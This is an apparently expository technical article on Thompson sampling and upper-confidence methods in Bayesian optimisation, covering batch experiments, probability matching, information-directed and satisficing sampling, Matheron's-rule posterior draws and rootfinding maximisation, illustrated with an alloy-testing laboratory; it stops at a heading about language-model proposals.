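The standard bonus did badly because it values a list as if every item had its highest plausible click rate at once, and a hundred independent items are very unlikely to all be that good. In a posterior draw, some items come out above their means and others below, so the errors largely cancel. Scaling the bonus down fixes most of the problem, and on the smaller lists the tuned version beat Thompson sampling. But the best scaling factor was different in each row, and in the last row it was zero, which is the greedy rule. Russo and colleagues found these factors by simulating the same problems on which they compared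 the rules, whereas someone running a live website gets only one attempt.

Thompson sampling still depends on the prior and the assumed noise level, which determine how wide the posterior is and so how much the laboratory explores. The laboratory can check both settings against data because they describe the alloy and the measuring equipment. GP-UCB needs them too, along with a multiplier that describes how much the laboratory should explore.

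### Several tests at once

Suppose the laboratory has five furnaces and must load all of them before any result comes back. Under the basic upper-confidence method, all five get the same recipe, since nothing changes the scores between choices. Under Thompson sampling, the laboratory takes an independent posterior draw for each furnace and loads the best recipe in that draw, so all five get the same recipe in only about 10% of batches.

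Repeating a noisy test still gives some information, but the fifth copy adds much less than the first, so users of upper-confidence methods add a way to spread the batch out. One approach, local penalisation, lowers the score of any point close to one already in the batch. Another uses the fact that the posterior variance does not depend on the results, so the laboratory can shrink the variance as soon as it has chosen a test, leave the mean unchanged, and recompute the scores. With a multiplier of 1.5 and the same noise as before, this second approach puts recipe 2 in three furnaces and recipe 1 in two.

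That is a sensible batch, so upper-confidence methods can handle parallel tests, but Thompson sampling needs no such addition. Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017), in *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling*, apply it unchanged even when tests finish at different times. Whenever a furnace becomes free, the laboratory adds the new result to its data, takes a fresh draw and reloads that furnace, ignoring the four tests still running. It makes each choice without up to four results that it would have had if it ran one test at a time, but no furnace stands idle. Kandasamy and colleagues also tried adding an explicit diversity scheme, which made little difference or slightly worsened the results.

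How well the batch is spread depends on the accuracy of the posterior, and *Asynchronous Batch Bayesian Optimisation with Improved Local Penalisation* (2019) gives this as the method's main disadvantage. If the model puts the probability that recipe 1 is better at 98%, all five furnaces make recipe 1 in about 90% of batches. This is reasonable if the model is right, but it wastes four furnaces if the model is overconfident. The draws also have to be accurate. *B3O* (2026) notes that a batch is diverse only if the sampled functions are distinct enough, so a numerical shortcut that makes them too alike would bunch the tests together.

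The five draws are also uncoordinated. In the two-recipe example, about 9% of batches contain no test of recipe 2. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, since choosing points by separate draws takes less computation than searching for the best whole batch but doesn't guarantee the best set of points.

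### Is matching probabilities wasteful?

Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is best. This is a form of probability matching, which psychologists usually discuss as a mistake. Suppose a lamp shows red 60% of the time and green 40%, at random, and a player has to guess each colour in advance. Many people guess red about 60% of the time, which makes them right with probability $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$, whereas always guessing red would make them right 60% of the time. Thompson sampling has the same shortfall in any single round, which looks like a serious objection to it.

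The difference is that the player sees the lamp's colour whatever the guess was, while a doctor learns only about the treatment the patient received. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give an example that fits this case. Suppose an old treatment is known to cure half of all patients. A new one cures either three quarters of them, with probability 0.4, or one quarter, with probability 0.6. Doctors who always choose the treatment more likely to be better will use the old one. They learn nothing about the new one, so the probability stays at 0.4 and they never switch. Their expected loss is $0.4\times0.25=0.1$ cures per patient, or 100 per thousand patients.

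Matching loses slightly more at first, $0.48\times0.25=0.12$ expected cures for the first patient. But 40% of the time that patient gets the new treatment, and the result changes the probabilities for every later patient. The lamp's odds stay at 60/40, but the doctors' 60/40 describes their uncertainty about a fixed fact, so their probabilities move towards 0 or 1 as evidence comes in. A regret bound in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) limits the expected loss under Thompson sampling to about 26 cures over the first thousand patients.

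Russo and Van Roy use the two treatments to show why randomness helps. If a deterministic rule depends only on the current posterior and ever selects the old treatment, the posterior doesn't change, so the rule selects the old treatment in every later round. An upper-confidence method with a fixed multiplier of 1 starts with the new treatment, but drops it permanently once failures outnumber cures by two. Even if the new treatment is better, there is a 1 in 9 chance that this eventually happens. At that point the new treatment still has a 7% chance of being better, and Thompson sampling would continue to give it to about 7% of patients. GP-UCB avoids this problem by increasing $\beta_t$ with the number of rounds, so that it eventually tries a neglected option again.

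The reply fails when every option is equally informative. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, study a pair of coins where one wins with probability 0.7, for example, and the other with probability 0.3, but the gambler doesn't know which is which. A win with the first coin is exactly as strong evidence as a loss with the second, so the gambler learns the same amount from either coin. If the gambler's beliefs are 60/40, backing the favourite has an expected regret of 0.16 on the next toss, and matching has 0.19. Matching adds 0.03 of regret and no information, so the psychologists' objection is correct here.

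### What Thompson sampling minimises

Thompson proposed the rule without deriving it from any objective. Qu and colleagues supply one for the case of two options. Let $M$ be the expected value of whichever option is better, and let $x$ be the expected reward in the next round, which depends on how often the laboratory picks each option. A high $x$ means exploiting the current favourite and a low $x$ means exploring the other option. They prove that Thompson sampling picks the $x$ that minimises

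$$(M-x)^2+\nu x,\qquad \nu=\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\Delta,\ \mathrm{sign}(\Delta)\bigr),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two options' values and its sign records which option is better. The first term is the squared one-step regret, and minimising it alone would give the greedy rule. The second term penalises greed by an amount that depends on how uncertain the laboratory is.

In the two-recipe example, $M$ is about 1.16 and $\nu$ is 0.48. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x=M-\nu/2$, or about 0.92, which matches the expected strength calculated earlier for Thompson sampling.

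Almost any rule fits this form if $\nu$ is set to twice the rule's one-step regret, so the formula explains little by itself. For Thompson sampling, though, $\nu$ has a simple meaning. Qu and colleagues show that it equals the variance of the sign, which measures doubt about which option is better, multiplied by the average loss from picking the wrong one. In the example, these two factors are 0.94 and 0.51. The penalty disappears when the laboratory knows which recipe is better, and it is large when the laboratory is unsure and the wrong recipe would be much worse.

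Qu and colleagues prove that multiplying the penalty $\nu$ by any constant other than 1 makes the rule commit permanently to one option under some prior, even though the other may be better. Suppose that recipe 1's strength is known to be exactly 1.0 and recipe 2 is unchanged. With half the penalty, the best $x$ is above 1.0, so the laboratory makes recipe 1 every time and never learns about recipe 2. If the known recipe instead has strength 0.8 and the uncertain one has mean 1.0, doubling the penalty makes the laboratory choose the known recipe every time, although its strength is below the other's mean and making it provides no new information.

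Qu and colleagues measure how much Thompson sampling loses by comparing it with a policy that minimises the expected sum of squared one-step regrets over an unlimited number of rounds. They chose this target because total regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{T}$ times the square root of that sum. Any policy with a finite sum, including Thompson sampling, therefore has regret that grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. Dynamic programming gives the optimal policy by calculating the value of each choice from the values of all the posteriors it could lead to.

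There is an exact solution when one option is already known. Let the known option be worth 0 and let the other have a normal posterior. The probability of trying the uncertain option depends only on its mean divided by its standard deviation:

| Mean ÷ standard deviation | Optimal for squared regret | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| −0.276 | 100% | 39% |
| −0.5 | 40% | 31% |
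| −1 | 8% | 16% |
| −2 | 0.4% | 2.3% |

In the top row the options have equal means, so trying the uncertain one loses no reward on average and is the only way to learn. Thompson sampling still chooses the known option in half of such rounds. In the bottom rows it tries the uncertain option more often than is worthwhile. An upper-confidence method with a multiplier of 0.276 would match the optimal policy in the top row and switch options at the same threshold, but it would never try the uncertain option below that threshold.

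For two options with unknown success rates and uniform priors, Qu and colleagues approximated the optimal policy and ran 200,000 simulations. After 20 rounds, the optimal policy's regret was 30% lower than that of Thompson sampling. This is because Thompson sampling responds to uncertainty about which option is better, even when picking the less promising option would do little to reduce it. Suppose one option has a Beta(5, 4) posterior and the other a Beta(7, 7). The first has the higher mean and has had fewer trials, so it is the better choice for both immediate reward and learning. Thompson sampling still picks the second 39% of the time. An upper-confidence method that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean would pick the first whatever the multiplier, because its mean and standard deviation are both larger.

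Qu and colleagues calculated how much squared regret Thompson sampling would accumulate from each possible posterior. They then made each choice as if Thompson sampling would take over from the next round. In this small problem, that change closed about 90% of the gap. The method needs a table of every posterior the experiment might reach, which is feasible for two success rates over a few dozen rounds but not for a Gaussian process. The benchmark is also optimal only for squared regret, so some other policy might have lower ordinary regret.

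### An informative option that cannot win

Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the optimum, so it never picks an option that cannot be the optimum. This usually avoids wasted trials, but it is a weakness when trying such an option would show the experimenter where the optimum is.

Suppose one of 100 boxes pays 1 every time, the other 99 pay nothing, and each box is equally likely to be the paying one. A notice names the paying box, but reading it uses up a round and pays nothing. The sensible plan is to read the notice first and open the correct box from then on. A player using Thompson sampling never reads the notice, because reading it cannot be the best-paying option. The player instead opens boxes in random order until one pays. The number of failures before the paying box is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, so the average is 49.5.

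Upper-confidence methods have the same fault, because the highest plausible value of reading the notice is 0, which is lower than that of any unopened box. This example simplifies one by Russo and Van Roy, in which the informative option gives a small reward that identifies the winner.

They also give a more realistic version, in which exactly one of 64 ingredients is active and an equal mixture of $k$ ingredients has strength $1/k$ if it includes the active one and 0 otherwise. The optimum is the active ingredient alone, so under either rule the laboratory tests pure ingredients one at a time, with 31.5 failures on average. It could instead mix half of the remaining candidates in each test and find the active ingredient in six tests. The first of these tests would give up no expected strength, because a pure ingredient has strength 1 with probability 1/64 and a mixture of 32 has strength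 1/32 with probability 1/2, so both have an expected strength of 1/64.

Russo and Van Roy's remedy is information-directed sampling, which puts an explicit price on information. It measures uncertainty about the optimum by the entropy of its distribution, $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that option $i$ is the best. Entropy is zero when the optimum is known and largest when all options are equally likely. The information gain $g$ of a choice is the amount by which it reduces the entropy on average. In each round the experimenter picks the probabilities of the options so as to minimise

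$$\frac{(\text{expected one-step regret})^2}{g}.$$

With 100 equally likely boxes, the entropy is $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits. Opening a box has an expected regret of 0.99 and an information gain of only 0.08 bits, because the box will probably be empty, leaving 99 candidates. The ratio is about 12. Reading the notice has a regret of 1 but removes all 6.64 bits, so its ratio is 0.15 and the player reads it first. The same calculation leads the laboratory to halve the list of ingredients.

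Information-directed sampling also corrects the excess exploration in the previous comparison. In simulations by Qu and colleagues, its regret over 20 rounds was almost identical to that of the squared-regret optimum. Both policies randomise between at most two options in any round, however many there are, whereas Thompson sampling gives some probability to every option that might be the best.

Information-directed sampling requires calculating the information gain of each option, which can be very demanding when there are many options or the model is complicated. Thompson sampling needs only a draw from the posterior. Information-directed sampling also looks just one step ahead. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) describes an option that identifies the optimum after two tries but gives no information after one. Its information gain is zero at the start, so a rule based on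 the gain from the next try provides no reason to choose it. Information-directed sampling can also reintroduce a tuning parameter. Hirling and colleagues use a version with an adjustable exponent, whose settings range from the greedy rule to one based mostly on information.

This weakness matters less in a typical alloy search, where almost every untested recipe has some chance of being the best and a test near a promising recipe is informative about the peak anyway. Russo and Van Roy themselves say that simpler methods such as GP-UCB work very well for Gaussian processes on continuous spaces. The weakness matters more when the experimenter can gain information separately from reward, for example by running a diagnostic test that doesn't treat the patient.

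### When nearly optimal is good enough

The other weakness is that Thompson sampling chooses each point with the posterior probability that it is the exact optimum. If a laboratory has a recipe that is almost certainly within 1% of the best, but almost certainly not the best, Thompson sampling will nearly always choose a different recipe to test.

Russo, Tse and Van Roy (2017), in *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling*, show that Thompson sampling can keep exploring forever when there are infinitely many unrelated options. In their example, each option has a fixed reward, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and one noiseless try reveals it. Even if the best option so far has a reward of 0.999, some untried option is better. Every posterior draw therefore peaks at an untried option, so the experimenter never uses the same option twice, and the average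 regret stays at 0.5 per round.

Their alternative, satisficing Thompson sampling, adds a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

1. Take a posterior draw and find its highest point, as usual.
2. Look through the options already tried, in the order of their first use, for one whose value in the draw is within $\varepsilon$ of that maximum.
3. Use the first such option, or the highest point of the draw if there is none.

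With a tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.1$ in the example, an experimenter using the satisficing version tries new options until one gives a reward of at least 0.9, which takes ten tries on average, and then stays with it. Suppose the experiment has a 1% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts 100 rounds on average. The expected total regret is then 50 for Thompson sampling and about 9 for the satisficing version. If the experiment lasts 10,000 rounds on average, the expected regret is 5,000 for Thompson sampling and less than 100 for the satisficing version with a suitable tolerance.

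Satisficing Thompson sampling still matches probabilities, but it uses each previously tried option with the posterior probability that it was the first satisfactory one. This target is easier to find than the optimum. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) develops this into a general method, which chooses a target that is nearly optimal but takes less information to identify, and samples from that target's distribution.

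Upper-confidence methods can have the same problem, depending on the multiplier. An untried option in the example has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.29. With a multiplier of 2, its score is 1.08, which no tried option can reach, so the experimenter never settles. With a multiplier of 1.4, its score is 0.90, and the experimenter stops at the first option whose reward exceeds 0.90, just as with a tolerance of about 0.1. A multiplier that grows with time, as in GP-UCB, eventually restarts the search.

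The 2017 paper also reports simulations with 250 options, in which the satisficing rule's regret per round fell faster than Thompson sampling's in the early rounds. Russo, Tse and Van Roy built these problems so that good options would be much easier to find than the best one, so the results illustrate the idea but don't show how often such problems arise. The experimenter also has to choose the tolerance, and settling for an option 0.05 below the best loses 0.05 in every later round. With a finite list of options and enough rounds, ordinary Thompson sampling will catch up.

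## How the draw is computed and maximised

Thompson sampling needs only one posterior draw per round, whereas estimating how likely each option is to be the best takes many. For $n$ options with jointly normal values, each of those probabilities is an integral over $n$ dimensions, and the number of draws needed grows quickly with $n$. On a 50-by-50 grid, which has 2,500 options, a typical probability is 1/2,500, and the error has to be smaller than that. Menet and colleagues found that a smooth estimate on such a grid took more than $2{,}500^2$ (about six million) draws.

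### Drawing on a grid

If the options form a finite list, the draw can be exact. Let $\boldsymbol\mu$ hold the posterior means of all $n$ options and let $\boldsymbol\Sigma$ hold their posterior variances and covariances. The computer then works as follows:

1. Find a matrix $\mathbf{L}$, with zeros above its diagonal, such that $\mathbf{L}\mathbf{L}^\top=\boldsymbol\Sigma$. This is the Cholesky factorisation.
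2. Draw $n$ independent standard normal numbers and put them in a vector $\mathbf{z}$.
3. Compute $\mathbf{g}=\boldsymbol\mu+\mathbf{L}\mathbf{z}$ and choose the option with the largest entry.

The entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are independent with variance 1, so $\mathbf{L}\mathbf{z}$ has covariance $\mathbf{L}\mathbf{L}^\top$, which is $\boldsymbol\Sigma$.

Take the pair of recipes from the first section, after one test of recipe 1. The posterior means are 1 and 0.5, the variances are 0.5 and 0.875, and the covariance is 0.25. The factorisation gives

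$$g_1 = 1 + 0.707\,z_1,\qquad g_2 = 0.5 + 0.354\,z_1 + 0.866\,z_2.$$

If the random numbers are $z_1=-0.4$ and $z_2=0.9$, then $g_1$ is 0.72 and $g_2$ is 1.14, so the laboratory tests recipe 2. Over many repetitions, recipe 2 has the larger value 30% of the time, which matches the formula for two options.

The factorisation takes about $n^3/3$ operations, so doubling the number of grid points multiplies the work by eight. This is easy with a thousand points. But suppose an alloy has six adjustable proportions and the laboratory considers ten values of each. The grid then has a million points, the matrix $\boldsymbol\Sigma$ fills 8 terabytes, and a computer that performs a trillion operations per second needs nearly four days to factorise it. GP-UCB takes far less computation on the same grid because it needs no covariances between grid points. After 30 tests, it takes about a thousand operations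 per point, or a billion in total.

On a grid, the chosen point follows the posterior distribution of the best grid point exactly, apart from rounding. The function's true peak may lie between grid points.

### Building a function from random waves

To avoid the grid, the computer needs a formula for the whole drawn function, which it can then evaluate anywhere. Random Fourier features provide one for any kernel that depends only on the difference between two points, such as the squared exponential. A theorem by Bochner shows that such a kernel is an average of cosine waves. A function drawn from the prior is therefore approximately a sum of $J$ waves,

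$$f(x)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{J} w_i\,\phi_i(x),\qquad \phi_i(x)=\sqrt{2/J}\,\cos(\theta_i^\top x+\tau_i),$$

with random frequencies $\theta_i$, random phases $\tau_i$ between 0 and $2\pi$, and independent standard normal weights $w_i$. For the squared exponential kernel, the frequencies are normal with standard deviation $1/\ell$, so a short lengthscale gives rapid waves and a wiggly function.

In one dimension, the covariance between the values at two points $x$ and $x'$ is the average of $2\cos(\theta x+\tau)\cos(\theta x'+\tau)$ over the waves. That product equals $\cos(\theta(x-x'))$ plus a term that depends on the phase and averages out to zero. For two points one lengthscale apart, the remaining cosine averages $e^{-1/2}$, or 0.61, which is the kernel's correlation at that distance. With a finite number of waves, the average is slightly off. For example, with a thousand waves, two distant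 points that should be uncorrelated typically have a correlation of about 0.03, positive or negative.

To draw from the posterior, we keep the waves fixed and estimate their weights from the data, as in linear regression. The matrix $\boldsymbol\Phi$ has a row for each test and a column for each wave. The weights have a normal posterior with mean $\mathbf{A}^{-1}\boldsymbol\Phi^\top\mathbf{y}_t$ and covariance $\sigma^2\mathbf{A}^{-1}$, where $\mathbf{A}=\boldsymbol\Phi^\top\boldsymbol\Phi+\sigma^2\mathbf{I}$. Sampling the weights once gives a function whose value and slope can be computed at any point.

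As data accumulate, the method's draws vary too little, a problem called variance starvation. Suppose the laboratory uses 100 waves and has run 100 noiseless tests, all at low furnace temperatures. The results give 100 equations for 100 weights, which in general have a single solution. Every draw is then the same function, even at high temperatures where the laboratory has tested nothing, so sampling no longer leads it to explore.

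The failure starts well before the number of tests reaches the number of waves. *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues, 2020) shows draws built from 2,000 waves that fit well after four tests but visibly deteriorate away from the data after a thousand. The paper explains that waves efficiently represent the prior, which behaves the same everywhere, but poorly represent a posterior, which is narrow near the tests and wide elsewhere.

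### Matheron's rule

Wilson and colleagues therefore use waves only for the prior and add the data separately. They rely on a formula that the geostatistician Georges Matheron presented in the early 1970s and that astrophysicists rediscovered in 1991 for simulating the universe. Let $f_0$ be a function drawn from the prior. A posterior draw is

$$g(x)=f_0(x)+\mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}_t+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\bigl(\mathbf{y}_t-\mathbf{f}_0-\boldsymbol\varepsilon\bigr),$$

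where $\mathbf{f}_0$ holds the values of $f_0$ at the tested recipes and $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$ holds freshly simulated measurement noise.

The sum $\mathbf{f}_0+\boldsymbol\varepsilon$ is a simulated set of results that the laboratory might have recorded if $f_0$ were the true alloy. The bracket is the difference between the real and simulated results. The factor in front of it spreads this difference to nearby recipes, using the same weights as the posterior mean.

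For the pair of recipes, the laboratory tested recipe 1 and recorded 2. Suppose that the prior draw gives strengths of −0.6 and 0.3, and the simulated noise is 0.4. The simulated result is −0.2, so the gap is 2.2. The weights are 1/2 for recipe 1 and 1/4 for recipe 2, which gives

$$g_1=-0.6+\tfrac12\times2.2=0.5,\qquad g_2=0.3+\tfrac14\times2.2=0.85.$$

Recipe 2 is higher in this draw, so the laboratory tests it next.

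Rearranging the rule shows why it is correct. The terms that contain $\mathbf{y}_t$ add up to the real posterior mean. The remaining terms are $f_0(x)$ minus the posterior mean that the laboratory would have computed from the simulated results, which is the error it would have made if $f_0$ were the truth. A posterior draw is therefore the real estimate plus a simulated estimation error. This error averages zero, so the draws have the right mean. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025), a tutorial, also checks the covariance. The cross terms subtract the learned part of the prior covariance twice and the final term adds it back once, which leaves the posterior covariance.

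The simulated noise is easy to forget in code, and omitting it makes the draws vary too little. In the example, the draws for recipe 1 would have a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the laboratory would explore too little.

*Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020), a longer paper by the same team, describes the rule as sampling before conditioning on the data instead of after. The change of order saves nothing on a grid, where the prior draw still needs a large factorisation. It pays off when the computer builds $f_0$ from waves:

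1. Draw frequencies, phases and weights to make a prior function $f_0$.
2. Evaluate $f_0$ at the tested recipes and add simulated noise.
3. Subtract these simulated results from the real ones.
4. Solve a linear system with one equation per test, which gives a coefficient $v_j$ for each tested recipe $x_j$.
5. Add the correction $\sum_j v_j\,k(x,x_j)$ to $f_0(x)$.

The correction is a sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each test. Each new result adds a bump, so the correction can keep fitting new data, whereas the fixed number of wave weights becomes less flexible as tests accumulate. With a thousand waves and thirty tests, evaluating the draw at a new recipe requires computing about a thousand cosines and thirty kernel values. Wilson and colleagues call the method decoupled sampling.

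Decoupled draws have exactly the right mean, and their errors come only from the approximate prior. Wilson and colleagues prove that the average error in the posterior covariance is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{J}$, so halving that bound takes four times as many waves. The point the laboratory chooses has nearly the same distribution as the optimum. A small error in the function can still move its highest point a long way if two peaks are nearly equal in height, but then they are also almost equally good under the model.

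Wilson and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling on objective functions drawn from a known prior and compared ways of drawing from the posterior. Sampling on a finite set of points did well in two dimensions but fell behind in higher dimensions. Draws made only of waves worked while there were far more waves than observations, but after that they often did worse than simpler methods. Decoupled sampling matched or beat the alternatives in every case shown. Poor results for Thompson sampling in an experiment may therefore be due to the way the draws were made.

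### When there are thousands of tests

When there are many results, the linear system becomes the bottleneck, since the number of operations needed to solve it exactly grows with the cube of the number of tests. Sparse Gaussian processes replace the results with an estimated distribution for the function's values at a smaller set of inducing locations. With 10,000 tests and 200 inducing locations, this cuts the work from roughly $10^{12}$ operations to $4\times10^{8}$. To make a posterior draw, the computer samples values at the inducing locations and corrects $f_0$ to pass through them. The chosen point then follows the distribution of the optimum under the sparse model, whose error adds to the error from the waves. Using more inducing locations, rather than more waves, can reduce the sparse model's error. *Gaussian Processes Sampling with Sparse Grids under Additive Schwarz Preconditioner*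 (2024) combines Matheron's rule with inducing points on a sparse grid, which has far fewer points than a full grid.

Another option is to keep all the data but solve the system approximately, improving the coefficients $v_j$ step by step. *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025), a dissertation, combines such iterative solvers with Matheron's rule to avoid forming the posterior covariance matrix. Stopping the solver early leaves some error in the correction, and further steps reduce it. According to the dissertation, the prior draw can also take a lot of computation. It can be made without waves. On regularly spaced points, for instance, the covariance matrix sometimes has a structure that allows fast exact draws.

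### Finding the highest point

Once the computer has a formula for the draw, it must maximise it, and draws have many local peaks. A draw fluctuates everywhere, whereas an upper-confidence curve varies mostly near the data, because the posterior mean and standard deviation are smooth and level off farther away. With the squared exponential kernel, a one-dimensional prior draw has on average about 0.28 peaks per lengthscale, or roughly three over ten lengthscales. The number of peaks grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

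The usual approach is to start at many random points and climb uphill from each. A climb usually ends on a nearby peak, so at least one start has to land in the area around the highest one. If this area covers a quarter of each ingredient's range, one random start in 16 lands there with two ingredients, but only about one in a million with ten. If every start misses, the laboratory tests a lower peak of the draw, and its choice is no longer a sample from the distribution of the optimum, even if the draw was exact.

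Adebiyi, Do and Zhang (2024), in *Optimizing Posterior Samples for Bayesian Optimization via Rootfinding*, choose the starting points from the draw itself. They use Matheron's rule to split the draw into a prior function and a correction for the data. The correction is smoother than the prior function, so adding it usually moves the prior function's peaks only slightly. The highest of these peaks are therefore good places to start climbing, as are tested points where the draw is high.

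Listing all the peaks of the prior function would be hopeless in high dimensions, so Adebiyi and colleagues make it a product of one-dimensional random functions, $f_1(x_1)f_2(x_2)\cdots f_d(x_d)$. This requires a box-shaped search region and a kernel that is itself a product over the inputs, as the squared exponential is. They write the method for minimisation. For maximisation, the steps are:

1. Draw one random function for each input.
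2. Find every point where its slope is zero, by fitting a polynomial to the slope and computing all the polynomial's roots. Add the two ends of the range.
3. Combine these coordinates into the 500 highest peaks of the product.
4. Evaluate the posterior draw at those 500 points and at the tested points, and keep the best of each set.
5. Climb from every point kept and take the highest result.

The method saves most of its work in step 3. With five candidate coordinates for each of 16 inputs, there are about 150 billion combinations. But the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the computer can add one input at a time and keep only the best 1,500 combinations so far. A partial combination outside that group cannot become part of one of the best 1,500 later. The work grows with the total number of candidate coordinates, which is 80 here.

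Adebiyi and colleagues checked how many starts the method needs by running it with up to a thousand from each set. One start from each set usually found the best known peak, and they recommend 25 peaks of the prior function and 50 tested points for nearly exact results. They then compared rootfinding with random starts and a genetic algorithm on the same draws. In two and four dimensions, random starts reached almost the same heights in almost the same time. In 10 and 16 dimensions, rootfinding found much higher points in less time.

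### Results of rootfinding against other rules

Adebiyi and colleagues also tested whether better maximisation improves the search for the true optimum. They ran Thompson sampling with rootfinding on five standard test functions and on the design of a ten-bar truss, with 20 runs of each method. The competing methods included GP-UCB and expected improvement, which evaluates the point with the largest expected gain over the best result so far. For each competing method, they ran local searches from as many starting points as for rootfinding, but chose the points at random.

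| Problem | Inputs | Thompson sampling with rootfinding |
|---|---|---|
| Schwefel function | 2 | best |
| Rosenbrock function | 4 | competitive |
| Levy function | 10 | competitive |
| Ackley function | 16 | best |
| Powell function | 16 | best |
| Ten-bar truss | 10 | best |

GP-UCB and expected improvement tended to lead early, but Thompson sampling overtook them later. The runs lasted 200 rounds on the two smallest problems and 800 on the other test functions, after ten initial evaluations per input. A laboratory that can run only thirty tests would mostly see the early rounds, when Thompson sampling was behind. The workshop paper *Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Rootfinding* (Adebiyi, Do and Zhang, 2024) reports the same pattern on the Schwefel and Levy functions.

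The high-dimensional results are weaker evidence for Thompson sampling than they look, because the prior draws are products of independent normal variables, which are not normal. Adebiyi and colleagues acknowledge that their prior function matches the Gaussian process only up to its third moments. In ten dimensions the mismatch is large: at any one point, a correct prior draw with standard deviation 1 is within 0.67 of zero half the time, whereas a product of ten standard normal variables is within about 0.002 of zero half the time and is occasionally enormous. The error disappears with one input, but with ten or sixteen the chosen point is not close to a sample from the distribution of the optimum. Part of the advantage over other versions of Thompson sampling could therefore come from the altered draws, not from better maximisation.

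Averaging $N$ independent posterior draws and maximising the average makes the choice greedier, so the method no longer chooses each point with its posterior probability of being the maximiser. Dividing a single draw's deviation from the posterior mean by $\sqrt{N}$ has the same effect. In tests on three functions, raising $N$ from 1 to 10 improved the results on all three, while 50 and 100 were slightly worse than 10. The best $N$ depends on the problem and is not known in advance, so $N$ is a tuning parameter much like the multiplier in GP-UCB.

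### A case where the upper bound is harder

For a Gaussian process on a continuous space, the upper-confidence curve is usually easier to maximise than a draw, but for some linear models the draw is easier. Suppose a factory divides limited labour, materials and machine time among many products. Its total profit is $\theta^\top a$, where $a$ lists the quantities made and $\theta$ lists the unknown profits per unit. The resource limits are linear inequalities, so the possible plans form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners.

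Under Thompson sampling, the factory draws one set of unit profits and finds the best plan for them. This is an ordinary linear program, which standard software solves even with thousands of products. Under the upper-confidence rule, the factory has to maximise

$$\mu^\top a+\beta\sqrt{a^\top\boldsymbol\Sigma\,a},$$

where $\mu$ and $\boldsymbol\Sigma$ are the posterior mean and covariance of the unit profits. The square root makes the score curve upwards, so mixing two plans can score lower than either of them.

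For example, suppose the factory splits one hour between two products. Their hourly profits have means 1.0 and 0.9, and independent standard deviations 0.3 and 0.6. With $\beta=1$, making only product 1 scores 1.3, an even split scores about 1.29, and making only product 2 scores 1.5. The score falls at first as the factory moves away from product 1, so a hill climb that starts there misses the higher-scoring plan. In a posterior draw, profit changes at a constant rate as the split changes, so a hill climb reaches the draw's best plan from any starting point.

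With two products, the factory can compare both ends, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of products. Russo and Van Roy point out that maximising the upper-confidence score here is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm that always worked would also solve a large class of problems for which most researchers believe no such algorithm exists. The factory might still find a good plan with an approximate search, as laboratories do when they maximise a draw.

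Thompson sampling can also be easier than an upper-confidence method when the posterior has no formula. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods generate a random walk through the possible parameter values that spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. After a long enough walk, the current position is approximately one posterior draw, which is all that Thompson sampling needs. An upper-confidence method needs a high quantile for every option, and estimating each one can take extensive simulation. If the walk stops too soon, the draw still depends on the starting point, and the identity fails by an amount that is hard to measure.

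### Estimating the distribution of the optimum directly

Some methods skip the draw and work with the distribution of the optimum itself. LITE, the fast estimator from Menet and colleagues, needs only the mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$ of each option. Its simpler version, F-LITE, replaces the unknown maximum with a fixed threshold $\kappa$ and sets

$$q_x=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\kappa}{\sigma_x}\right),$$

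which is the probability that option $x$ exceeds the threshold. Exactly one option is the best, so the computer raises or lowers $\kappa$ until the probabilities add up to 1.

For recipes A, B and C from the earlier table, the threshold is about 0.50, and F-LITE gives them probabilities of 30.9%, 34.5% and 34.5%. These are within half a percentage point of the table's figures for independent draws, so F-LITE has the same bias against A.

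A more accurate version, A-LITE, also allows for uncertainty about how high the best competitor will be. In both versions, the work grows almost in proportion to the number of options, whereas counting winners accurately takes work that grows with the fourth power. On a problem with 10,000 options, Menet and colleagues cut the computing time from 21 days to 30 seconds. They measured accuracy by total variation distance, in percentage points:

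| Problem | Independent options, computed numerically | A-LITE | F-LITE | Best earlier fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, one input | 6.7 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 37.0 |
| Gaussian process, two inputs | 6.6 | 7.5 | 10.9 | 15.1 |
| Drop-wave test function | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Quadcopter controller | 9.0 | 8.7 | 11.1 | 14.3 |

A laboratory that chose its next test from LITE's probabilities would therefore follow the identity only roughly. For ordinary Thompson sampling, one joint draw follows it more closely, whenever the laboratory can compute one. LITE is more useful for tasks that need the probabilities themselves, such as making shortlists or measuring how much uncertainty about the optimum remains.

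Menet and colleagues also link LITE to upper-confidence methods by proving that F-LITE's probabilities maximise an average upper-confidence score. The score's multiplier depends on how often the rule chooses the option, and is 0.80 for an option chosen half the time and 2.67 for one chosen 1% of the time. Rarely chosen options therefore get a larger bonus, which spreads the probabilities over many options.

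### Proposing candidates with a language model

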